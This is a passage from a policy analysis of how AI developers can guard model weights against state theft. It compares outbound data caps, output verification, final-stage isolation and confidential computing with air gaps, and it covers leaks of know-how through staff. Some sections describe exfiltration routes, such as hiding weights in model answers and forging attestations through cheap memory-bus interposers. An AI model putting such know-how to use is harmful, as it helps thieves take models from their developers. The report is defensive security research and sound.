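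A cap is most useful if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success from the daily chance of detection. If the daily chance of detection were 0.5 percent, for example, a 24-day theft would go unnoticed 89 percent of the time and an eight-month theft about 30 percent of the time. An eight-year theft would almost certainly fail.

A cautious developer could therefore base its cap on the smallest copy it thinks would be useful to a thief. If that copy is 40 gigabytes, a cap of 5 percent a year allows 2 gigabytes a year, or about 16 tokens of text per second, which is probably too little for a research team. Future compression methods could make caps much less attractive.

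### Whether researchers can work behind a cap

Some legitimate research produces a lot of data. For example, interpretability researchers often record a model's internal activity as it reads text. Suppose the example model has 100 layers, and each layer represents a token as 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes each. A full recording would take 3.2 megabytes per token, so about 16,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, would use up the 50-gigabyte annual allowance.

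Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping this work inside the enclave. This avoids the problem but is inconvenient for researchers who do not yet know what to look for, or whose analysis software is outside.

Text is easier to shrink. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to shorten its answers, then compressed them using a smaller model, which the recipient also needs. The result was about 3 percent of the original size. At that ratio, 1.6 kilobytes a second could carry about 13,000 tokens a second instead of 400, which is plenty for a large research team.

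Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model improves its own answer by asking a large model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to cross the boundary. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But much of the improvement came from letting the small model think again. On one set of school math problems, it corrected 23 percent of its mistakes with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. The 3 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how much compression can help a research team with a capped connection. Neither method's results apply much to recordings of a model's internal activity, because the tests covered only chat, math, science and code answers.

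Choosing the right limit is also hard. RAND's 1 percent limit for the capped server at SL3 would allow 10 gigabytes a year for the 1-terabyte version. But RAND also suggests giving researchers 1 gigabyte a month each, for perhaps 50 accounts. If they all used their full quota, 600 gigabytes a year would leave the server.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether caps work, perhaps because they had different systems in mind. A cap suits a research cluster that holds a very large model and sends out small results. It does little to protect a small model, and it could make a public service unworkable.

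### Capping the servers that customers use

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that developers might be able to cap uploads even from their public services. It reasons that a company would rarely use far more computing to run its best model than to train it. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. The total number of tokens it ever writes might then be similar to its number of parameters, or 2 trillion tokens for the example model. All of that output would fit in 25 gigabytes if compression reduced each token to a tenth of a bit, which the post treats as optimistic.

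This now looks unrealistic for a popular model. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a tenth of the peak rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give, 100,000 chips would generate 2 trillion tokens in under six hours. The author, who says he is not a security expert, gave the idea about a 25 percent chance of cheaply preventing all theft that does not involve physically entering the data center. He gave it about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. The 25 percent estimate seems too high for a mass-market service, but it is more plausible for a model with few users.

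Redwood Research also points out that an intruder who cannot copy the weights could still run the model on the hacked servers without any monitoring. It considers this much less bad than theft but still potentially very harmful. An air gap would prevent a remote intruder from doing this, while a capped connection would only limit how much of the output they could see.

If a public service has to send out too much data for a tight cap, the developer can check what it sends. A hacked server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which a separate, trusted server repeats queries with the same random settings and compares the answers. Small hardware differences can change a few words, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. In the best reported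 result, it cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief needed only 40 gigabytes, it would take about eight days.

An attacker can leak weights slowly by hiding them in the mismatches that the check tolerates. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore proposes a method that adds up the evidence over many answers. In tests on four models, the method raised no false alarms, and on every model it caught an attacker who did not know the random settings, typically within 6 to 14 answers. But when the attacker knew the settings, the slowest leaks were still undetected when the test ended after 250 answers.

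On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected. At that rate, a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens of answers to steal the 1-terabyte version of the example model. That is roughly 1,700 times what Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude in three months, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore think such checks can slow bulk theft enough but cannot protect small secrets.

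Capping each server separately also makes it harder to load the model. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-machine test, ordinary use of a model sent about 10 kilobytes a second between machines, but loading it briefly exceeded their limit of 1 megabyte a second. A developer would have to load the weights by another route. Redwood Research suggests physically carrying them from the training site to the serving site.

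### Isolating only the end of a run

If a developer does 95 percent of a run's computing on a connected cluster and the last 5 percent in a sealed hall, a thief who steals the last connected checkpoint needs to supply only the remaining 5 percent. Isolating the final stage is therefore poor protection against a state whose own AI companies know how to finish a model.

Isolating the final stage gives more protection now that reinforcement learning takes a large share of training computing. If the sealed stage is half of the run, a thief has to supply the computing for that half, along with suitable practice tasks and a way to grade the results. But the sealed hall also has to do ten times as much computing as in the first example, so the measure loses much of its cost advantage over isolating everything.

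Reinforcement learning suits a sealed hall in some ways, because the model can practice coding and math offline and the huge amount of text it generates never has to leave. Tasks that need the live web are harder to set up.

Distillation is a more serious problem. If the developer later sells the finished model, a thief with the earlier checkpoint can train it on the finished model's answers and recover some of what that model learned in the sealed hall. Isolating the last stage therefore makes most sense for a model that the developer will not sell and whose most dangerous abilities come mainly from that stage.

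Early checkpoints may already be dangerous, so a fixed switching point is risky. A developer could test the model throughout the run and disconnect it well before it reaches a worrying level of ability. The sealed hall would have to be ready by then, and staff would have to delete the copies saved while the model was connected or move them to a vault.

If staff unplug the cluster that started the run instead of carrying the checkpoint to a new hall, they would have to wipe or replace the cluster's storage before reconnecting it. An intruder may have planted malicious software on the machines while they were connected, and that software could hide a copy of the finished weights and send it out once the cluster is back online.

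### How Anthropic uses outbound caps

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as more experimental than most of the 100-plus security controls the company was adding, but does not give a rate.

Anthropic said it had already had to learn how data left its systems to do this work, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before being caught. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step toward this.

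This is good evidence that a leading company can run some form of cap while serving customers, but weak evidence that a cap can stop a state. Anthropic's security goals at the time did not cover state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who work for a state or can access systems that process the weights. The company's staff have continued to work on the problem, and Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored the 2025 study on checking answers, the April 2026 study on compressing them and the October 2026 study on detecting slow leaks.

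### How the partial measures compare with an air gap

A tightly capped connection could give a training or research cluster most of an air gap's protection against the theft of a very large model. Premise 6 is therefore doubtful for a developer that cares mainly about its weights. It is stronger for one that also fears sabotage, the loss of research secrets or an intruder who runs the model on the cluster itself, because a capped connection still lets instructions in and small files out.

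Capping the connection should cost less than an air gap, since staff can work remotely and install software updates over the network. But the saving may be modest, because RAND expects SL4 measures to require much larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than SL3. The table assumes the developer adopts each measure alone.

| Measure | Remote intruders | Insiders | Implants | Theft from connected copies |
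|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint vault | Protects unused copies, but not weights in working memory | Limits who can reach stored copies; drive handlers remain a risk | Offline copies help recovery from sabotage | No protection |
| Outbound cap | Can delay bulk theft by years; small secrets can still leak | Slows copying over the network, but not onto drives | Slows bulk theft unless the cap itself contains the implant; does not stop sabotage | Protects only copies behind the cap; impractical for a popular service |
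| Isolated final stage | Protects the finished model while it stays isolated, but not earlier checkpoints | Little protection | Blocks network theft during the last stage; does not stop sabotage | No protection |
| Air gap around all training | Blocks network theft of every checkpoint and of small secrets | Little protection against drives or memory | Blocks network theft; makes sabotage only a little harder | No protection |

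## Confidential computing and encrypted weights compared with an air gap

An air gap protects weights by sealing off the place that holds them, while confidential computing protects them inside the chip. In principle, a developer could use it to run a model on a connected server, even one that another company owns, without letting anybody copy the weights. Confidential computing may be the most serious challenge to premise 6, that nothing cheaper achieves most of an air gap's protection. In mid-2024, RAND thought it would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but was not yet ready for production.

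### How a chip gets the key to the weights

Encrypting a file protects it in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a walled-off area called a trusted execution environment. Suppose a developer wants to run the example model on a rented server:

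1. The developer encrypts the weights at its own site and copies the encrypted file to the server. The decryption key stays on a separate machine, the key server.
2. As the rented server starts, its chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware and program it has loaded. Changing one line of the program would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed report is called an attestation.
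4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved. If so, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and uses them to answer queries. Only the answers leave.

The owner of the rented server can still switch it off or delete the file, but should see nothing except encrypted data.

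An attestation proves which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the developer approves a program with a flaw that exposes the weights, the attestation will still look normal. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the chip to run only signed code that the developer has audited and that outputs only the model's responses. RAND also wants the key to originate inside the protected area and never leave it. This is stricter than the arrangement above, where a thief could steal the key server's copy.

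These conditions suit inference better than research, because every new version of a researcher's code would need approval before it could touch the weights.

### What current accelerators offer and lack

The technology has matured since 2024. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, customers can move a model into a protected area on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips without changing their code. Nvidia also tested Blackwell with the Qwen 3.5 model and found little slowdown with few or many users and with short or long texts. Nvidia was testing its own product, and the test covered inference, not training.

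Thiergart and colleagues nonetheless find that commercial accelerators fall short of what SL5 needs. On Blackwell, both the isolation of the accelerator's memory and the checking of its code depend on a protected area in the CPU, the ordinary processor that manages the server's accelerators. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may be able to get around the accelerator's as well. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can refuse the CPU access to their memory, whatever software the CPU is running. They also point out that vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop.

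Another gap is that attackers can misuse approved code. Running a model takes many small operations, each of which may be harmless alone. An attacker who controls the host computer could run approved operations in an order the developer never intended to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and see two promising defenses. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator does not have to trust the CPU, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a developer can merge many operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This second approach needs no help from the chip maker but may make the software harder to build.

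Outsiders also struggle to check Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component, the driver module that connects the GPU to the operating system, was open source. The researchers experimented with it, reported security weaknesses to Nvidia, and had to make informed guesses about some of the rest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a presentation of similar work, calls the technology a major step forward but notes that although messages between the driver and the GPU are encrypted, some information about those messages is not.

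That leak falls far short of stealing terabytes of weights. The closed design is a bigger concern for a developer that expects OC5 operations, because the developer has to trust much of the protection without being able to inspect it, whereas its own staff can at least trace the cables in an air-gapped system.

Newer hardware fills some of the gaps. Nvidia lists the chips of its Vera Rubin platform as in full production, and one rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes the platform as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every connection between chips. This is important for large models because even the compressed version of the example model needs a server with eight chips. A frontier training run would still have to protect traffic among many racks. Encrypted connections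 also do not guarantee protection against someone with physical access, since researchers broke into encrypted memory in 2025.

### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. All three use a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device for their Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros. It gave them access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. They say an attacker would need only limited physical access to the server's main board, which maintenance staff have, and would leave no trace. The WireTap attack exposed the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations. According to the researchers, quoted in the forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a hacker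 with these keys can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the WireTap team then extended its method to the newer DDR5. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000, but the team built theirs from secondhand parts for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a malicious administrator would already have.

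TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted pattern, so an attacker who watches the patterns can learn to recognize certain values and work out a secret key. Chip makers accepted this weakness when they expanded protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix current processors with an update.

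The researchers attacked the CPU's memory, so their results don't mean that they copied a large model out of a GPU. An accelerator's main memory is much harder to tap because it is in the same package as the processor. But Chuang and colleagues did not need to touch the accelerator. With a stolen Intel key, they could sign false attestations, and they could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's checks. A key server that relied on the same checks could send a thief the key for a frontier model.

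The thief might not have to enter the developer's data center. If the key server accepts any genuine chip, a state could buy a server of the right type, extract its signing key without time pressure, and use that key to impersonate a protected machine. The developer can prevent this by listing the individual chips it owns and refusing all others, so that a thief would have to get access to one of the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure location.

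The vendors do not plan to stop these attacks on existing products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In effect, both companies leave physical security to whoever runs the data center. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

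The vendors' position is reasonable for a developer that guards its own building and wants extra protection against hackers. Schneier's objection applies to a developer that rents servers and relies on the chips to protect its weights from the servers' owner. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than the $1,000 RAND budgets for an amateur operation, although using it takes much more skill than most amateurs have. For a state, the main obstacle is therefore getting to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, likewise argues that the attack is cheap and fast once someone gets in, even briefly or through an insider.

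### RAND's sealed module

At SL5, RAND expects each production copy of a model to sit in a sealed module that can run or fine-tune it but never output its weights. This would be a much larger version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use to protect encryption keys. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already keep their most important keys in modules that can sign certificates with a key but never let anyone take it out.

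In ordinary confidential computing on a commercial accelerator, an employee authorized to sign new code could sign a program that writes the weights to a file. RAND wants the sealed module's limits built into the hardware so that no signature can override them. The weights themselves, not just the key to them, would exist only inside a protected area surrounded by a tamper-proof case. RAND specifies Level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3 for the case, but the standard has only four levels, so a builder would need the guidance from national security agencies that RAND also recommends.

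At SL5, a developer could store weights either in such modules or on a completely isolated network. RAND considers the modules "far more robust" because they leave an attacker much less to attack. On an isolated network, several people acting together can still reach the weights, and the protection fails if staff misconfigure a system or ignore a rule. A module's hardware limits what any group of employees can do. The module would also withstand a break-in better than an ordinary server in a locked hall.

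This argument is persuasive about insiders, but it compares a familiar type of network with a device that RAND had never seen built. The modules also would not replace the other defenses, because RAND would keep them inside a setup that meets its SL4 rules, including the capped connection. A website-signing key takes up at most a few kilobytes and is used for one simple operation, whereas the compressed example model takes up a terabyte and needs eight powerful chips, with cooling and fast connections to other modules. If one chip failed, technicians could not open the case to replace it.

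RAND left several other design questions open in 2024. Developers want to copy weights quickly from one module to another when demand rises, but any copying function could also leak them. Researchers who fine-tune a model like to choose the formula that scores its output during training. RAND warns that someone free to choose any formula could design one that reveals the weights, so the module would have to restrict the choice. It is also unclear how modules could share updates during a large training run without leaking information.

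Since then, no company appears to have announced a module that meets RAND's description. The Vera Rubin rack comes closer than earlier products because it protects a whole group of chips together, but its owner can still decide what code to approve. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around every part of an accelerator that handles unencrypted data. They warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chip makers for them while the chips are still being designed.

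### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust the chip, because it lets a computer calculate with numbers without decrypting them. It is far too slow for frontier models. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took more than ten minutes on one GPU to run one short text through BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. The example model is about 18,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, one pass through it would take more than four months on one GPU, or almost two minutes on 100,000 GPUs that shared the work perfectly. A model makes one such pass for each token it writes. THOR also encrypted only the text, and encrypting the weights as well would take even more computing.

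### Where each approach fails

The table compares an air-gapped training site, which does not encrypt weights in use, with a connected server that uses commercial confidential computing.

| Threat | Air gap | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Blocks theft over the network, and use of the model from outside | Hides the weights even from someone who controls the operating system, unless the chip's software or the approved program has a flaw; the intruder may still be able to query the model |
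| Malicious administrator | Little protection, since the administrator works inside | Hides the weights from people who run the servers, but not from people who approve code or control keys |
| Physical attacker | Does not stop a break-in, but the thief has to carry the data out | Outside the vendors' promises; cheap equipment has defeated the CPU's protection |
| Compromised chip maker | A hidden change to a chip has no network route for sending weights out | May fail completely, because isolation and attestation both depend on the maker |
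| Misuse of the permitted interface | Outsiders cannot reach the interface, but staff can | No protection; customers can still distill the model |

The two approaches have different weaknesses, so a developer gains a good deal by using both. If the weights at an air-gapped training site are not encrypted while in use, an administrator like Snowden could copy a checkpoint to a drive and walk out with a working model. With confidential computing, the copy would be encrypted, and his accomplices outside could not reach the key server inside the site. He would need help from someone who can approve code or release keys.

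The air gap in turn helps against forged attestations. A foreign intelligence service that extracts a signing key from its own server cannot send forged attestations to a key server with no outside connection. The gap also limits the damage from a backdoor added to a chip during manufacture. The backdoor might expose the weights to other machines in the hall, but the attacker would still need a way to get them out.

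Confidential computing is the better choice for an inference fleet, because an air gap or a tight outbound cap would limit how much text the servers can send. The fleet still needs guards, a list of accepted chips and limits on what customers can do.

For training, premise 6 still holds if the developer expects OC5 operations. To rely on confidential computing instead of an air gap, such a developer would have to trust closed designs on thousands of chips, keep every physical attacker away from them, and audit research code that changes constantly. Confidential computing also does little to protect methods and results that researchers read on their own screens. Against ordinary remote hacking, it could protect the weights almost as well as an air gap, probably with much less disruption. A developer worried mainly about OC3 attackers could reasonably choose it instead.

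RAND's plan for SL5 uses both approaches. If the initial training cannot take place inside sealed modules, the developer would train the model on a completely isolated network and load the weights into modules there. No other storage device would be allowed to carry the weights out. Until such modules exist, a developer that wants to serve an isolated model has to carry the weights out on encrypted drives to commercial chips, and its key server becomes one of its most valuable targets for attackers.

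## Whether guarding weights matters if methods leak through people

A developer could isolate its training and encrypt its weights inside the chips, and still lose its lead because a rival learned how to build the same model from the people who built it. This is the main objection to premise 1, that capable states will try to steal frontier weights and that success would do great harm. The objection runs as follows:

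1. Much of AI progress comes from algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train.
2. Many of these insights fit in a short conversation.
3. The people who know them talk to others and change jobs.
4. A rival who learns them can train an equally good model without ever seeing the weights.
5. Isolating the weights therefore delays the rival very little.

There is good evidence that methods are valuable and that they leak. The claim that a rival can then train an equally good model is weaker, because the rival also needs enough chips.

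### How valuable insights are, and how small

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take this figure from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing to train an equally good model. The estimate covers a period before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training, and the rate may have changed since.

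Better methods, including distillation, helped DeepSeek make up for a lack of chips. Its V3 and R1 models reportedly competed with leading US models on several tests despite using about a tenth as much computing power. But DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. The $5.6 million it reported for V3 covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

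A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, but valuable insights are often small. A useful trick for tuning a model may take a few sentences, and experts told RAND that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Weights are much harder to move, since a thief would probably have to take hundreds of gigabytes of the example model.

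### What it would take to keep methods secret

RAND consulted 20 experts on AI research, safety, hardware and software security, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks each grade of attacker could carry out and how well defenses would work. In findings RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these judgments with published cases and listed 44 methods of attack. Most also appear on RAND's list of attacks on weights. The six new ones include drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, getting it from a former employee, and reading it over someone's shoulder.

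The experts consistently named human intelligence as the top threat. This category includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants, but employees who say too much at a conference or a party are also a major risk. The experts thought some routes, including former employees, were feasible even for amateurs (OC1). These are the opinions of a small group, and RAND did not try to measure how much damage stealing any particular insight would do.

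RAND defines five security levels for insights, parallel to its levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. At level 3, a developer divides its research into compartments open only to listed people, and bans personal devices from AI research. At level 4, it adds air-gapped networks, soundproof rooms, reviews of what researchers publish, and strict rules on foreign travel. It also requires staff to report certain relationships.

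At level 5, the most sensitive insights exist only on completely isolated networks in hardened buildings. Researchers can't work on them remotely, face travel bans, and may have to live on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, which is awkward because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

Even with measures like these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider completely isolating insights "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". The experts also disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth their cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded rooms and similar protections were essential against states, while some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that they were.

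A developer therefore cannot count on keeping its methods from a determined state, but it still has reason to guard the weights. RAND assumes in its security levels for insights that the developer already protects its weights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. An isolated research network like the SL5 Network would also protect code and documents, though not what people remember. The objection that methods will leak anyway is strongest against an air-gapped training facility whose researchers keep their code and notes on connected computers.

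### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began founding his own AI company in China. He pitched investors on an AI supercomputer based on Google's designs. In December 2023, shortly before he quit, he copied the files to his own computer.

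In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

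An outbound cap would not have stopped Ding. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes. Under RAND's suggested SL4 cap for the example model, sending that much would take about an hour. An air gap around the documents would have blocked the uploads, although he could still have tried to print the pages or copy them to a drive.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for almost a year at Google, so a trained spy could presumably do better. But the case is weak evidence that know-how alone lets a rival catch up. The files covered Google's chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but prosecutors described Ding's plans and investor pitches, not a finished supercomputer.

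### Staff who change employers

Know-how can also move legally when employees change jobs. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI amended its complaint, and in June she dismissed the case permanently, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

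The amended complaint focused on an engineer named Li, who OpenAI says never worked there. Konduparty (2026) reports that the judge considered asking candidates about their previous work a routine part of hiring. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* reports the trade-secret lawyer's explanation that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets, and that downloaded files alone would not be enough. The law can punish someone who copies files, as it did Ding, but it gives a developer much less protection against a former employee using what they remember.

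Some researchers also move from American to Chinese companies. Tencent made Vinces Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025, and it had hired another former OpenAI researcher by July 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. Experienced researchers bring general knowledge of what works even if they keep every specific secret, though changing jobs is not evidence of theft.

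The flow of people to China may be smaller than such examples suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, followed 100 Chinese AI researchers at US institutions and found that 87 were still at one six years later. Only ten had gone to work for Chinese institutions, but those ten researchers tended to be very influential, and two had founded startups. These low numbers are only modestly reassuring, because one person can carry an important idea.

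### Why a rival still needs chips

A stolen model works immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But a good method can improve every model a rival trains afterward, and stolen weights give the thief only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

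Whether stolen weights or stolen methods are more useful to a rival depends largely on its chips. The compressed example model runs on one server with eight chips, so a criminal group or small state could use stolen weights. It could do little with the training methods itself, though it might sell them to a better-equipped buyer. Some methods for fine-tuning or prompting are an exception, because a small group can apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download.

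Larger rivals can train their own models, but a shortage of chips still holds them back. Each year, the computing used for frontier training grows fivefold and better methods make it three times as effective, so effective computing grows about 15-fold. The table gives estimates of how long a rival would need to match the leader's current model at that rate, if the rival's computing stays at a fixed share of the leader's.

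| Rival's computing, compared with the leader's | Delay if the rival knows the leader's methods | Delay if its methods are a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 5 months |
| Half | 3 months | 8 months |
| A third | 5 months | 10 months |
| A tenth | 10 months | 15 months |

Leaked methods save the rival about five months in every row. That would erase the leader's advantage over a rival with equal computing power, but a rival with a tenth of the computing power would still be ten months behind. These rough estimates leave out differences in data and engineering skill. A leak of one or two methods would save less than a full year of progress.

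The shortage of chips in China may also ease. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) describes ByteDance seeking an engineer who knows Chinese-made chips, and Z.ai advertising that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. This is weak evidence about frontier language models, which could need far more computing than an image model, but it suggests that Chinese companies are preparing to depend less on Nvidia. If they succeed, leaked methods will become more useful to them, and stolen weights will save them less time.

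### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and trail the leading US models by some months. Stealing a leading model's weights therefore gives the thief an advantage only until the thief could train or download an equally good model.

Suppose a free equivalent of the stolen model appears six months after the theft. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power gains six months by stealing the weights, whether or not it knows the leader's methods. A rival with half the computing power gains six months if its methods are a year behind, but only three if it already knows the leader's. A rival with equal computing power and the same methods gains no time, though it still saves the cost of training.

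Because a stolen model loses value so quickly, delaying a theft can be almost as good as preventing it. If a cap on outbound data makes a thief spend five months copying a model that will have a free equivalent in six, only one month of the head start is left. Fast progress makes partial measures more attractive relative to a full air gap.

This reasoning applies best to a single theft of a model already on sale. A spy with lasting access could copy each new model as it appeared, so the rival would never fall behind. Unreleased models also hold their value longer, since they are stronger than the ones on sale and outsiders cannot distill them.

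A short head start can also be enough to do serious harm. During the two months when only selected organizations had Claude Mythos Preview, a thief with a copy could have looked for the same software flaws those organizations were trying to fix, to use in attacks. A free model with similar abilities released a few months later would have done much less damage if the organizations had fixed the flaws by then.

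### Stolen models that can do AI research

Someone who steals a model that can do AI research could gain methods as well as weights. The thief could use the model to look for better ways to train, and the model might already contain some of the developer's secrets. For example, a company that trains an internal coding assistant on its own research code may teach the assistant unpublished methods. RAND recommends controlling the use of insights as training data from level 2 onward.

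A thief could keep benefiting from a stolen model after free models catch up with it. Suppose the stolen model doubles the speed at which the thief finds better methods, and a free model matches it after six months. If better methods normally halve the computing needed every eight months, the thief gains six extra months of progress and needs about 40 percent less computing for later models. If the stolen model speeds up research by only 10 percent, the saving is about 5 percent. The harm from theft therefore depends heavily on how much the model adds to what the thief's researchers and existing models can already do.

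Researchers also need chips to test ideas, and every chip that runs a copy of the stolen model is unavailable for experiments. A thief with few chips might generate many promising ideas but have no way to find out which ones work at scale.

Automated research could also make methods easier to protect. If AI agents on an isolated network discover most new methods, fewer people need to know the details, and the same isolation can protect both the methods and the weights. This would partly address Aschenbrenner's concern that research secrets need protection more urgently than weights. Some people would still need to understand the work well enough to supervise it, and they could leak what they learned.

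### When leaks make isolation a poor investment

Isolating weights is most worthwhile when rivals are short of chips and the model is well ahead of anything they can download. This remains largely true even if staff leak the training methods, because such rivals lack the chips to train the model themselves. Isolation is even more worthwhile if the developer keeps the model for its own research, since a stolen copy could then help the thief catch up permanently.

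Air-gapping is a poor investment when a rival has about as many chips as the developer and regularly learns its methods. That rival can train an equivalent model itself, so isolating the weights mainly prevents it from saving on training costs. The developer would do better to spend the money on limiting each employee's access to secrets and on training staff to keep them. Isolation makes more sense if staff already keep the methods secret, because stolen weights could give the rival a model it would otherwise need about five months to match, along with clues to how the developer made it.

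Fast progress weakens the case for guarding weights if it comes from many companies at once, because free models then catch up sooner. But if much of the progress comes from the developer's own best model, the case is stronger, because a rival would need that model to keep pace.

In 2026, Chinese companies' limited access to advanced chips favors isolation, but the US lead is only a few months and researchers change jobs freely, which weakens the case for it. Premise 1 is therefore much more convincing for an unreleased model that can do a large share of AI research than for one the developer will sell within weeks. A developer can also protect some assets more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. That would be reasonable against rivals who lack chips, but risky if those rivals are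 about to get them.

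## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

Rules that keep spies away from a model can also keep out the people who check whether it is safe. RAND's requirements for SL4 and above never allow third parties access to the weights or to the protected setup that holds them. In late 2026, however, leading AI companies began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices.

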